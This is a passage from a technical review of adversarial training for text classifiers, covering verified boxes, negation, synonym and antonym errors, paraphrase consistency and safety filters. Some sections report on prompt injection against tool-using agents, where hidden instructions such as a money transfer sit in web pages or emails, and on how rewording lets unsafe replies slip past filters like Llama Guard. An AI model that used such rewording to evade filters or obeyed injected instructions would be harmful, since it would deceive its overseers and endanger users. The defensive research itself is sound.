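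Training on these boxes can also make a filter flag queries it shouldn't. All the boxes surround queries that the filter should flag, so a filter that flagged everything would pass every test. In a second set of experiments, Casadio and colleagues trained a filter on boxes that combined typos, word-level edits and rewrites by the language model Vicuna. The share of robot questions it caught rose from 91.29 to 98.63 per cent, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 95.68 to 84.97 per cent. With a larger encoder, the share of correct flags fell from 96.74 to 60.18 per cent. Flagging every query in that balanced dataset would score about 50 per cent. Accuracy on medical queries barely changed in the table above, so indiscriminate flagging does not explain the gains reported there.

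### Whether the set contains the right sentences

A certificate cannot prove that every sentence in the set should have the same label, because the verifier receives only a network, a region of vectors and a label, with no information about what the sentences mean. If a rewrite changes a sentence's correct label but its embedding is still included in the region, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier mislabels the rewrite.

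Several of the rules could change a sentence's correct label or make it unclear. Deleting "robot" from "Are you a robot?" leaves a fragment that is no longer a question about machines. Casadio and colleagues say they did not negate medical queries, because changing "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee" makes the label ambiguous, but their list of the edits used to count medical rewrites includes negation. Reordering words conflicts with the data, which contains the scrambled question "are robot you you a" as an example that the filter should not flag.

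Two annotators checked 290 pairs of original and rewritten queries. They judged that 85 to 98 per cent of the typos and word-level edits and 70 to 88 per cent of Vicuna's rewrites kept the label, depending on the annotator and the dataset. The annotators often disagreed about which rewrites had changed the label, with an agreement score of only 0.29, where 1 is perfect. The sample did not include Polyjuice's rewrites, on which the best medical results depend. Polyjuice generates counterfactuals, which are altered sentences that need not keep the original label.

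For robot questions, the annotators marked 20 and 24 per cent of Vicuna's rewrites as having the wrong label. Each box contains about four of Vicuna's rewrites. If 20 per cent are wrong and the errors are independent, about 59 per cent of boxes contain at least one sentence that the filter should not flag.

The study's own measure of this problem gives a much lower figure. Casadio and colleagues define the embedding error as the share of boxes that contain a sentence from the other class. They found at most 3 such boxes among 3,400 for robot questions and none for medical queries. One of these sentences was a rewrite of "Are you a chump?" The measure uses only queries from the other class and rewrites of them, so it misses any rewrite whose label changed while the box was being built. Most sentences in the other class are also easy to tell apart from the target queries. A more demanding test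 would embed near misses, such as "Do you own a robot?", and count how many fall inside a verified box.

It is also unclear how many new sentences the proofs cover. In the second set of experiments, Casadio and colleagues counted only rewrites inside verified boxes and reported 70.6 per cent for medical queries and 21.65 per cent for robot questions. The medical count seems to use the same rewrites that define the boxes, so each would automatically lie inside its own box. That would explain why the share of boxes verified for the medical filter before adversarial training, 58.71 per cent, nearly matches the share of rewrites inside them, 58.82 per cent. Running the classifier on those rewrites would have shown how it labels them, without any proof. The proofs are useful for sentences that nobody has written yet, and measuring how many of those fall inside the boxes requires paraphrases from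 people or programs that did not help build the boxes.

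## Whether training against small perturbations helps with linguistic rules

Training on perturbed embeddings can make a classifier easier to verify, but it doesn't necessarily help the classifier handle paraphrase or negation. A classifier that has learned not to react to small changes in its input may cope better with unfamiliar wording, but it may also ignore the difference between "the movie was good" and "the movie was bad" if their embeddings are close. Experiments have found gains, losses and no effect, and the result seems to depend mainly on which edits the training covered.

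### Small networks trained with interval bounds

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska ran a direct test in 2021, on networks that are tiny by current standards. They compared four designs with about 40,000 parameters each:

- A fully connected network gives every number in the input its own weights.
- A convolutional network applies the same weights to each run of three neighbouring words.
- An LSTM reads the words in order and updates a running summary.
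- A self-attention network lets each word draw information from the others.

Twenty networks of each of the four designs were trained on a standard set of film-review sentences. All the designs labelled about 90 per cent of the test sentences correctly.

They then used templates to produce sentences with negation, mixed sentiment (such as a bad plot in a good movie) and sarcasm. On negation, the fully connected and convolutional networks averaged 40 per cent and the other two designs 48 per cent. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, and a lower score suggests that the networks judged sentences by the adjective. A classifier that ignores negation will wrongly label "this movie is not very bad" negative and "it is false that this movie is very good" positive.

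To see whether norm-ball robustness would help, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained new networks with interval bound propagation, using L-infinity radii of 0.001 and 0.01. They trained only fully connected and convolutional networks, which the method supported. They tested these on the templates and on sentences from Barnes and colleagues (2019) that had the same three features. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

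| Rule | Network | Test sentences | Ordinary training | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Fully connected | Templates | 40 | 39 | 42 |
| Negation | Fully connected | Barnes and colleagues | 63 | 65 | 61 |
| Negation | Convolutional | Templates | 38 | 50 | 47 |
| Negation | Convolutional | Barnes and colleagues | 46 | 51 | 43 |
| Mixed sentiment | Fully connected | Templates | 47 | 29 | 28 |
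| Mixed sentiment | Fully connected | Barnes and colleagues | 70 | 72 | 71 |
| Mixed sentiment | Convolutional | Templates | 48 | 54 | 45 |
| Mixed sentiment | Convolutional | Barnes and colleagues | 55 | 46 | 55 |
| Sarcasm | Fully connected | Templates | 51 | 43 | 44 |
| Sarcasm | Fully connected | Barnes and colleagues | 71 | 56 | 52 |
| Sarcasm | Convolutional | Templates | 48 | 64 | 17 |
| Sarcasm | Convolutional | Barnes and colleagues | 31 | 58 | 16 |

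The clearest gain was for convolutional networks on negation templates, where accuracy rose from 38 per cent to 50 and 47 per cent, but this is only about chance. A network can reach 50 per cent by recognising some negations or by reacting less to words like "good" and "bad", and we can't tell from accuracy alone which happened. There was no consistent gain on the sentences from Barnes and colleagues.

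Fully connected networks lost the most on mixed-sentiment templates, where accuracy fell from 47 per cent to 29 and 28 per cent. On the other set of sentences, accuracy stayed at 70 to 72 per cent. A few templates produce all the test sentences of one type, so a change in how a network classifies one template can change many answers. I would therefore give more weight to the results on sarcasm, where the fully connected networks did worse on both sets.

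The sarcasm figures for convolutional networks are very weak evidence, because at the smaller radius, accuracy on the templates had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across the 20 networks. This could happen if nearly all the sarcastic sentences were negative, as both published example templates are. A network that gave them all the same label would then score close to 0 or 100 per cent.

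The balls were also very small, with the larger radius only about 0.3 per cent of the diameter of the embedding space, which La Malfa and Kwiatkowska put at 3.17. The ball around a word therefore probably contained no other word. If so, the losses did not come from training the networks to treat "bad" like "good". They suggest instead that the training treats every dimension of the embedding as equally important, and that making the network ignore small changes along all of them makes the embedding less useful. They also found that ordinary accuracy fell as the radius grew.

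### Training on the rule, and pretraining

In the same study, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska expanded the training data with sentences that follow the rule. They took these sentences from Barnes and colleagues' collection and tested the networks on the templates, so the networks could not succeed by memorising the test sentences. All figures are average accuracy in per cent, before and after this expansion.

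| Network | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 40 → 41 | 47 → 49 | 51 → 53 |
| Convolutional | 40 → 42 | 50 → 53 | 47 → 47 |
| LSTM | 48 → 64 | 51 → 64 | 56 → 48 |
| Self-attention | 48 → 60 | 55 → 56 | 52 → 62 |

The LSTM and self-attention networks learned something about negation that the other two designs did not, but the gains depended on how heavily the added sentences were weighted. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska gave these sentences extra weight to balance the much larger set of ordinary reviews. A factor of 500 produced no improvement, 750 produced the results above, and 1,000 or more made the networks worse. In a separate comparison of 30 networks with and without added negation examples, accuracy on unseen negated sentences rose from 49 to 55 per cent and ordinary accuracy fell from 90 to 88 per cent.

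BERT did far better after training on the ordinary reviews alone, with no examples of the rule. It labelled 79 per cent of the negation templates correctly and 86 per cent of the negated sentences from Barnes and colleagues. Its ordinary accuracy was 90 per cent, no higher than the small networks'. A larger LSTM with the same ordinary accuracy scored only 58 per cent on negation. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that BERT's advantage comes from its pretraining, when it learned to predict missing words in a huge amount of text. They trained only one BERT model, but the gap is much wider than any gain from interval bounds.

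Even so, BERT was not very robust to negation by the paper's own definition. On the scale where guessing scores 0, accuracies of 90 and 79 per cent correspond to performances of 0.80 and about 0.59. BERT would pass only if we accepted a drop, τ, of 0.21.

### Synonym training can increase antonym errors

Chen and colleagues asked whether making BERT and RoBERTa less over-sensitive would make them more over-stable. They used the training method from SAFER, which certifies a vote over synonym substitutions. At each step, the method randomly replaces words with near neighbours in an embedding space and trains the model to predict the original label. Each word's list of neighbours is a discrete analogue of the norm ball.

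Chen and colleagues tested a synonym attack, which could replace any number of words with neighbours from the lists, and an antonym attack, which could replace one word with an antonym from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The antonym attack succeeded if the model kept its answer. The tasks were entailment and deciding whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates. The researchers used antonyms only on pairs whose label an antonym was likely to change, so they left out neutral pairs and pairs of non-duplicate questions.

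The table also includes A2T, a milder method that trains on synonym replacements chosen because they fool the model. All figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Training | Entailment, synonyms | Entailment, antonyms | Questions, synonyms | Questions, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 21.2 | 44.9 |
| BERT | A2T | 21.7 | 56.5 | 14.7 | 36.3 |
| BERT | SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 | 4.8 | 50.1 |
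| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 30.9 | 55.9 | 18.9 | 40.5 |
| RoBERTa | A2T | 19.8 | 56.8 | 13.0 | 42.4 |
| RoBERTa | SAFER | 10.0 | 67.2 | 4.9 | 46.1 |

SAFER training greatly reduced synonym errors but increased antonym errors in all four comparisons. BERT showed the same pattern on two further datasets, where antonym errors rose by 2 and 9 percentage points. Smaller training batches further reduced synonym errors and further increased antonym errors. The argument about distance predicts this result, since a model that learns to ignore replacements within some distance will also ignore antonyms that are equally close.

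But reducing synonym errors doesn't always increase antonym errors. A2T cut BERT's synonym errors on entailment by about two fifths without increasing its antonym errors, and on question pairs it reduced both. For RoBERTa, it raised the success rate of antonym attacks by only 1 to 2 points. A moderate amount of synonym training may therefore add few or no antonym errors, while pushing the synonym error rate as low as possible does increase them.

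The antonym figures are also less reliable because nobody checked the labels of the individual edits. Some antonyms leave the label unchanged. For example, a premise about the weather still supports going outdoors after "great" is changed to "bad". The test counts a model as wrong when it correctly keeps its answer in these cases. SAFER training makes a model keep its answer more often in general, so some of the increase in "errors" may be correct answers.

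The result for antonyms does not necessarily extend to negation. Chen and colleagues also changed sentences such as "I can do it" to "I can't do it", or the reverse. As SAFER training reduced synonym errors, negation errors increased on question pairs, but entailment showed no significant trade-off. A model can apparently become less sensitive to replaced words and still respond to an added "not".

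### Pulling synonyms closer and pushing antonyms away

Chen and colleagues' remedy, balanced adversarial training, uses both kinds of edit during training. For an original text x, a program makes a synonym edit s and an antonym edit a. Let d be the distance between the model's internal vectors for two texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. One version of the method adds this term to the ordinary loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

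pairwise loss = α · d(x, s) + β · max(0, m − d(x, a)).

The first part pulls the synonym edit towards the original. The second pushes the antonym edit away until it is at least m from the original. The numbers α and β set the strength of each part. The other version compares the two distances directly:

triplet loss = λ · max(0, d(x, s) + m − d(x, a)).

This loss is zero once the antonym edit is at least m farther away than the synonym edit. Losses that pull some pairs together and push others apart are called contrastive.

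Suppose "the movie was good" is at distance 0.3 from "the film was good" and 0.2 from "the movie was bad", so the sentence with the opposite meaning is closer. With m and λ both equal to 1, the triplet loss is 0.3 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.1. If training changes these distances to 0.1 and 0.7, the loss falls to 0.4. An ordinary synonym method would reward only the first change and would not penalize "the movie was bad" for moving closer.

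Chen and colleagues got the best results with m = 1. Since no distance exceeds 1, the maximum in each loss has no effect at that setting, and the two losses differ only in their weights. The small differences between their results are therefore probably not evidence that one formula is better.

The table compares the triplet version with ordinary training, again using attack success rates in per cent.

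| Model and task | Synonyms, ordinary | Synonyms, balanced | Antonyms, ordinary | Antonyms, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, entailment | 36.6 | 25.7 | 57.5 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 30.9 | 27.5 | 55.9 | 33.0 |
| BERT, questions | 21.2 | 15.7 | 44.9 | 16.2 |
| RoBERTa, questions | 18.9 | 16.9 | 40.5 | 13.0 |

Both kinds of error fell in every row, and accuracy on unedited texts hardly changed. But balanced training lost much of SAFER's gain on synonyms. BERT's synonym rate on entailment was 26 per cent with balanced training and 11 per cent with SAFER.

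The gain on antonyms comes partly from training for the test, because WordNet supplied the antonyms for both. The score also improves whenever the model changes its answer, even if the new answer is wrong. In the weather example, a model that learned to change its answer after every antonym would get a better score despite being a worse classifier. To rule this out, we would need antonym edits with checked labels, including some edits that leave the label unchanged.

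*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) later applied the same idea to negation. It trains an encoder to place a sentence like "I will go to school" near the hedged version "I will probably go to school" and far from "I will not go to school". This addresses the cause of the problem with norm balls, since a ball around the original sentence is more useful if it excludes the negated one.

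### Perturbing the internal vectors of language models

Training on perturbed embeddings began as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary texts, and the evidence that it does so is stronger than the evidence that it makes models robust to edits. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) found that perturbing embeddings gave the best performance on new ordinary data, while training on edited texts made models more robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training on embedding perturbations does not reliably protect a model against content inserted into a text.

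In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) tried to make the perturbations behave more like paraphrases. They first compared Llama 2 13B's answers to 100 queries and ten paraphrases of each. The paraphrase that led to the worst answer tended to have an embedding unusually far from the original's, with a moderate correlation of 0.36 between this distance and the loss of quality. A small ball around the original's embedding would therefore tend to miss the paraphrases that lead to the worst answers.

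Their method, latent adversarial paraphrasing, drops the limit on distance. It adds a perturbation δ to the vectors that one layer of the model passes to the next, and alternates between two stages:

1. With the model fixed, find the largest δ that changes the language-modelling loss by no more than a small amount ε. This loss is high when the model finds the reference answer improbable.
2. With δ fixed, train the model to produce the reference answer despite the perturbation.

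The first stage maximises ‖δ‖ subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε, where J(δ) is the loss with the perturbation and J(0) the loss without it. Ordinary adversarial training instead limits ‖δ‖ and maximises the loss. Fu and Barez limit the change in loss on the assumption that a real paraphrase leaves the reference answer about as probable as before.

The constraint is a rough substitute for preserving meaning, since a perturbed vector could represent a different question to which the same answer is equally probable. It also means the model trains on perturbations that barely worsen its predictions, which may limit how much it learns from them.

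Fu and Barez tested the method on paraphrases that GPT-4 had written and people had checked. The table gives win rates in percent. A win rate is the estimated chance that GPT-4o-mini prefers the model's answer to one by GPT-4. "Worst" uses only the lowest-scoring wording of each query. The table also includes a version of the training that uses an ordinary norm bound.

| Model | Training | Average over wordings | Worst wording |
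|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 15.39 | 1.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | Norm-bounded | 14.98 | 2.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent paraphrasing | 15.48 | 1.99 |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary | 12.62 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B | Norm-bounded | 12.06 | 1.38 |
| Mistral 7B | Latent paraphrasing | 14.05 | 1.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | Ordinary | 13.24 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 13B | Norm-bounded | 13.81 | 2.50 |
| Llama 2 13B | Latent paraphrasing | 14.08 | 4.01 |

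Latent paraphrasing beat ordinary training on both average and worst-case scores for all three models, but the gains are small, at 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points for the average and 0.6 to 4.0 for the worst case. The results for Llama 2 13B come from only 40 queries. Llama 3 8B's score on the original wording, however, fell from 15.06 to 12.56 per cent.

The same paper gives some idea of how noisy these scores are. In a later experiment that removed parts of the method one at a time, the full method gave Llama 3 8B an average of 17.94 per cent and a worst case of 4.98 per cent. These are about 2.5 and 3 points higher than the table's figures for the same model and method, and both differences exceed the method's gain over ordinary training on that model. Removing the constraint on the loss lowered the average to 16.68 per cent and the worst case to 1.56 per cent. The constraint may therefore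 help, but noise of this size could hide or create such a difference.

The best result came after further training on preferences between answers. Llama 3 8B then averaged 31.5 per cent with latent paraphrasing and 24.6 per cent without it, although the worst case differed by only 0.3 points. It would be good to repeat that comparison, preferably on a classification task, where each text has a single correct label that paraphrasing should not change.

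### A text classifier that did transfer to paraphrases

The strongest evidence for positive transfer comes from *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026). Its classifier protects AI agents, which are language models that use tools and read material such as web pages and emails. An attacker may hide an instruction, such as one to send money, in that material. The classifier labels each sentence malicious or benign, and a program deletes those labeled malicious before the agent sees them.

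A fixed encoder represents each sentence by 2,048 numbers. Half of them are the sentence's own embedding. The other half measure how much the embedding of the user's request and the whole document changes when that sentence is removed. A small network then assigns the label. Liu and colleagues trained this network in two ways:

- The first perturbs the vector of each malicious sentence inside an L-infinity ball, with a radius equal to a quarter of the average size of the numbers. It takes one gradient step from a random starting point and trains the network to answer "malicious" at the result.
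- The second uses paraphrases of the malicious instructions that a language model wrote in seven styles before training began.

Neither method perturbs benign sentences. The setting α controls the weight of perturbed examples in training. For the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each malicious instruction over six rounds, using the outcome of each attempt to improve the next. None of these rewrites were in the network's training data.

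The table gives two percentages for each classifier on a set of tasks called AgentDojo. The first is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, and the second is the share of attacks that achieved their goal.

| Weight α | Ball: tasks completed | Ball: attacks achieved | Paraphrases: tasks completed | Paraphrases: attacks achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no perturbed examples) | 57.6 | 8.0 | 57.6 | 8.0 |
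| 0.005 | 57.7 | 6.6 | 57.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 49.4 | 4.2 | 50.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.05 | 44.0 | 2.1 | 41.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 44.0 | 1.9 | 24.6 | 0.0 |

Without any defence, 52.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded. Training on perturbations within the norm ball cut that share by half or more, even though the perturbed vectors need not correspond to any sentence. Up to a weight of 0.01, it did almost as well as training on real paraphrases.

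Both methods made the classifier delete more harmless sentences, so the agent completed fewer tasks. On AgentDyn, a harder set of tasks, a weight of 0.05 reduced the share of tasks completed from 36.7 per cent to 7.0 per cent with norm-bounded perturbations and 3.3 per cent with paraphrases. A classifier that deleted everything would also stop all attacks, so the gain in stopping attacks is useful only at low weights.

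Instead of using ball training, an operator could lower the score at which the classifier calls a sentence malicious. On AgentDyn, lowering this threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 allowed 6.9 per cent of attacks, the same share as ball training with a weight of 0.01, but the agent completed only 18.3 per cent of tasks, compared with 24.7 per cent after ball training. This favours training, though not decisively. Raising the threshold to 0.75 should delete fewer sentences, yet it also lowered the share of completed tasks, from 36.7 to 23.3 per cent, so the measurements must be noisy.

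It is a little surprising that the ball helped, because it was probably too small to contain many of the rewrites. Shifting each number by at most a quarter of the average size changes a typical vector by at most a quarter of its length. This rotates the vector by less than 15 degrees, so its cosine similarity to the original stays above about 0.96. Rewriting a whole sentence can easily move its embedding farther than that. The ball probably helped because training on it pushed the classifier's boundary away from the malicious examples in general, and many rewrites lay just beyond the old boundary.

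The training also required less than norm-ball robustness usually does. It never required the classifier to keep the label "benign" around a harmless sentence, so it could not train the classifier to ignore a small edit that makes a harmless sentence malicious. We should expect over-stability for the opposite edit, where a small change makes a malicious instruction harmless, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

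### Which perturbation sets help

These studies use different models, tasks and tests, so any general rule about perturbation sets is an inference from comparing them. The clearest warning sign is training that requires the original label for every edit in the set, when some of those edits change the correct label or closely resemble edits that do. The main example is SAFER training, which increased antonym errors. A contrastive loss can reduce this harm because it trains the model to distinguish synonyms from antonyms.

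Training on a set of perturbations that never change the label can still fail to help with linguistic rules. The balls in La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's experiment were too small to teach the networks anything about different words, and training on any ball around an unnegated sentence doesn't teach a network how "not" affects the label. Casadio and colleagues found that training on balls made boxes around rewritten sentences only slightly easier to verify, while training on the boxes themselves made a large difference.

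The number and variety of texts at the centres of the balls also matter. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, found that perturbing a fixed set of prompts left models vulnerable to simple rewrites such as a change of tense, and that adding more varied prompts removed much of this vulnerability. *MixAT* (2025) similarly centres some of the balls on paraphrases, so training covers both the new wording and the vectors around it.

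Perturbation training is therefore most promising when the goal is to recognise many wordings of one class, the encoder already places those wordings fairly close together, and some extra false alarms are acceptable. Detecting malicious instructions meets these conditions. Negation requires the label to change, and training on continuous perturbations alone did not reliably improve performance on it beyond chance in any of these experiments.

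## Whether training on linguistic rules helps with other edits

Rewritten sentences each have their own label, unlike the points in a ball, so they can teach a classifier what "not" does. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's LSTM and self-attention networks got better at negation after training on negated sentences. But nobody can list every edit in advance, so the value of this training depends largely on whether it also helps with edits outside the training set.

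### Adding labelled rewrites or penalising differences

Data augmentation adds rewritten texts to the training data with their correct labels. Consistency training instead adds a penalty when the classifier gives different scores to paraphrases of the same text. Suppose a classifier should score positive reviews at 1, but scores "the movie was good" at 0.9 and "the film was good" at 0.4. With squared errors, the two losses are:

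- Data augmentation: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.4 − 1)² = 0.37
- Consistency penalty: (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.25

The consistency penalty requires only that both sentences have the same correct label, so it works on unlabelled text. But a classifier that gives every text the same score has a penalty of zero, so researchers usually add the penalty to the ordinary loss on labelled texts, where such a classifier makes many errors.

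In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on a reward model, which scores the quality of language models' answers. They paraphrased the answers in the training data. One version of the model was trained to give each paraphrase the original's human rating, and another was trained with a consistency penalty added to the ordinary loss. They tested both on 28 kinds of edit, including paraphrases, typos and added quotation marks. The table gives the percentage of answer pairs that each model ranked correctly before and after the edits.

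| Questions | Ordinary training | Labelled paraphrases | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The consistency penalty gave the smallest drop in accuracy in every row, but partly because accuracy on the original texts was lower. On difficult chat questions, the drop shrank by about 8 points, and about half of that came from the lower accuracy on the original texts. On safety questions, the model trained with the penalty did worse than the ordinary one both before and after the edits.

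The training used only paraphrases but helped more with other edits. On reasoning questions, the drop from other edits shrank from 21.9 to 16.6 points, while the drop from paraphrases grew from 4.9 to 5.5.

Two robotics studies reached different conclusions about whether a consistency penalty is worth adding. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that penalising differences between paraphrases made a model that scores robots' progress more consistent and more accurate. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), which studies models that turn instructions into movements, reports that a consistency penalty gave no measurable benefit beyond data augmentation.

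### Six safety filters

Pinneri and Louizos used consistency training without labels. They studied two sizes each of the safety filters Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, wrote replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language. The same model then paraphrased the replies and judged which paraphrases kept the meaning.

They checked this judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Only 64 per cent of the pairs it accepted had a rating of at least 4. Counting only its most confident acceptances raised this to 92 per cent, but the judge then missed 93 per cent of the similar pairs. Most pairs in this test were not close paraphrases, so the judge's acceptances were probably wrong less often in the actual experiment. Even so, a model may miss errors in paraphrases it wrote itself.

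The table shows the label flip rate before training, in per cent, grouped by the filter's score for the original reply. A score of 0.5 or more counts as safe.

| Filter | Confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50 | 83 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75 | 77 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60 | 24 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 36 | 49 | 0.77 |
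| ShieldGemma 9B | 39 | 50 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53 | 51 | 0.49 |

Unsurprisingly, replies near the threshold flip. The figures for replies rated unsafe with high confidence are more worrying, because they suggest that simple rewording can often get a reply past the filter. But some of these flips may be correct, if the paraphrase softened the reply.

### Choosing a target without labels

For each set of paraphrases, Pinneri and Louizos calculate a target from the filter's scores and train the filter to move every score towards it. The mean is the obvious target, but it can disagree with how the filter classified most of the paraphrases. If five versions of a reply score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98, their mean is 0.51, which counts as safe, even though the filter classified three of them as unsafe.

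Their alternative converts the scores to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and sets the target according to their skew. If a few versions score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.20 here. If a few score much lower, it is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th percentile, which slightly favours "unsafe".

Training towards the mean often gave the lowest flip rates, but it did so by pushing scores up. Some filters no longer gave any reply a confidently unsafe score, and accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark with human safety labels, fell slightly. Training towards the median also reduced accuracy. Scores can drift upward because the target depends on the filter's current scores. If all the scores in a set rise together, the target rises with them and the penalty stays the same. The filter can therefore move towards the constant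 classifier that answers "safe" to everything.

### What the training changed

The next table shows results, in per cent, before and after training with the skew-based target. The "average" column is the unweighted mean of the flip rates for the three confidence groups.

| Filter | Average flip rate | Flips, original scored unsafe | Flips, original scored safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5 → 24.7 | 59.1 → 50.0 | 0.5 → 1.6 | 72.5 → 74.5 |
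| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9 → 18.2 | 79.5 → 36.8 | 1.3 → 2.9 | 68.7 → 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 65.4 | 1.5 → 2.3 | 80.8 → 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4 → 15.2 | 67.4 → 46.8 | 4.3 → 3.6 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 → 15.7 | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.1 → 1.8 | 47.7 → 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 → 6.5 | 63.6 → 33.8 | 0.8 → 3.6 | 48.0 → 49.1 |

The average flip rate fell by 58 per cent across the six filters, but this average is a poor measure. It gives the three confidence groups equal weight however many replies each contains, and it can change even when no label does. Pinneri and Louizos also tried temperature scaling, which makes scores less extreme without moving any across 0.5. Exactly the same replies flipped as before, but the average for the larger ShieldGemma fell from 29.8 to 1.1 per cent because replies had moved from one confidence group to another.

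The columns that split replies at 0.5 don't have this problem. For all six filters, flips became less common among replies originally scored unsafe, but for five of them, flips became more common among replies originally scored safe. The overall effect depends on how many replies are in each group. If 5 per cent of replies were in the unsafe group before and after training, the larger Llama Guard's overall flip rate would rise from 3.5 to 4.0 per cent. This could still be a good trade for a filter meant mainly to stop harmful replies, since the flips that let them through became rarer.

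Accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points for five filters and barely changed for the sixth. Pinneri and Louizos take this as evidence that the filters learned better representations of meaning. However, the skew-based target also tends to make a filter stricter, and that alone might have raised accuracy. Training towards the mean made filters more lenient, and their accuracy was lower, which also fits this explanation. Comparing the trained filters with the original ones at a higher threshold would help to separate the two effects.

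Invariance to ordinary paraphrases carried over only partly to new styles. Pinneri and Louizos tested this by rewriting replies as Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. After training, the flip rate for confidently unsafe replies fell for all six filters, for example from 84.9 to 27.3 per cent for the smaller Llama Guard. For confidently safe replies, it rose for three of the six, including the larger Granite Guardian, where it went from 18.9 to 26.9 per cent. That filter's flip rate for ambiguous replies also rose, from 68.9 to 72.0 per cent.

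### Transfer between very different edits

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin tested transfer between edits that have less in common. They trained retrievers, which search a collection for relevant passages, rerankers, which put those passages in order, and reward models. Each model had one of five kinds of extra training:

- string edits, which change, delete or swap characters and words at random
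- token swaps chosen using the gradient
- perturbed embeddings
- inserted text
- paraphrases, with a consistency penalty added to the labelled loss

In most of the attacks, a search made up to 512 edits to a bad answer or irrelevant passage to try to make it score higher than a good one. The table below gives the attack success rates for reward models, in per cent. The insertion attack added an unrelated sentence to a good answer and succeeded if the score rose. In the "suggested swaps" attack, a language model proposed words that fit the context.

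| Training | String edits | Gradient-based swaps | Suggested swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| String edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Gradient-based swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Inserted text | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
| Combined, without paraphrases | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

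Training on one kind of local edit helped with others. Across the three types of model, the strength of string-edit training correlated with robustness to gradient-based swaps at 0.81 to 0.87. The strength of training on embedding perturbations correlated with robustness to string edits at 0.40 to 0.75. Training on local edits did not reliably help against inserted text. String-edit training raised the success rate of sentence-insertion attacks on rerankers from 21.1 to 23.0 per cent.

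Paraphrase training transferred least. Its correlations with robustness to the three editing attacks ranged from −0.24 to 0.20, so Tamber and colleagues left it out of the combined method. Combining the other four methods usually gave the best protection. One exception was gradient-based swaps, which succeeded in 94.5 per cent of cases against the combined reranker and 88.3 per cent against the reranker trained on those swaps alone. The combined method slightly improved ordinary performance for retrievers and rerankers but slightly reduced it for reward models.

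None of these attacks was a paraphrase, so the results do not show whether paraphrase training helps with paraphrases. They do seem to conflict with the results of Wu and colleagues, who found that paraphrase training helped with many other edits. Wu and colleagues fixed their edits in advance, whereas Tamber and colleagues searched for damaging ones, often until the text was nonsense. This difference can't fully explain the conflict, because paraphrase training also gave little protection against single edits in most of Tamber and colleagues' tests. The strength of the penalty may also matter. Tamber and colleagues chose strengths that kept ordinary performance high, while Wu and colleagues used a strong penalty and lost some accuracy.

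### Kinds of paraphrase left out of training

Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, tested how far invariance extends by leaving out whole kinds of paraphrase. They used 1,400 sentences, each with about 24 paraphrases in eight styles and 21 edits that changed its meaning. For each of seven language models, they looked for 256 directions of the kind Dasgupta and colleagues sought, which respond more to meaning than to wording. They measured this as selectivity, the squared response to changes of meaning divided by the squared response to paraphrases. A value above 1 means changes of meaning have the larger effect.

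They then repeated the training without two of the styles and divided the selectivity on those two by the selectivity on the rest. The table gives the range of this ratio across all seven models and two versions of the method.

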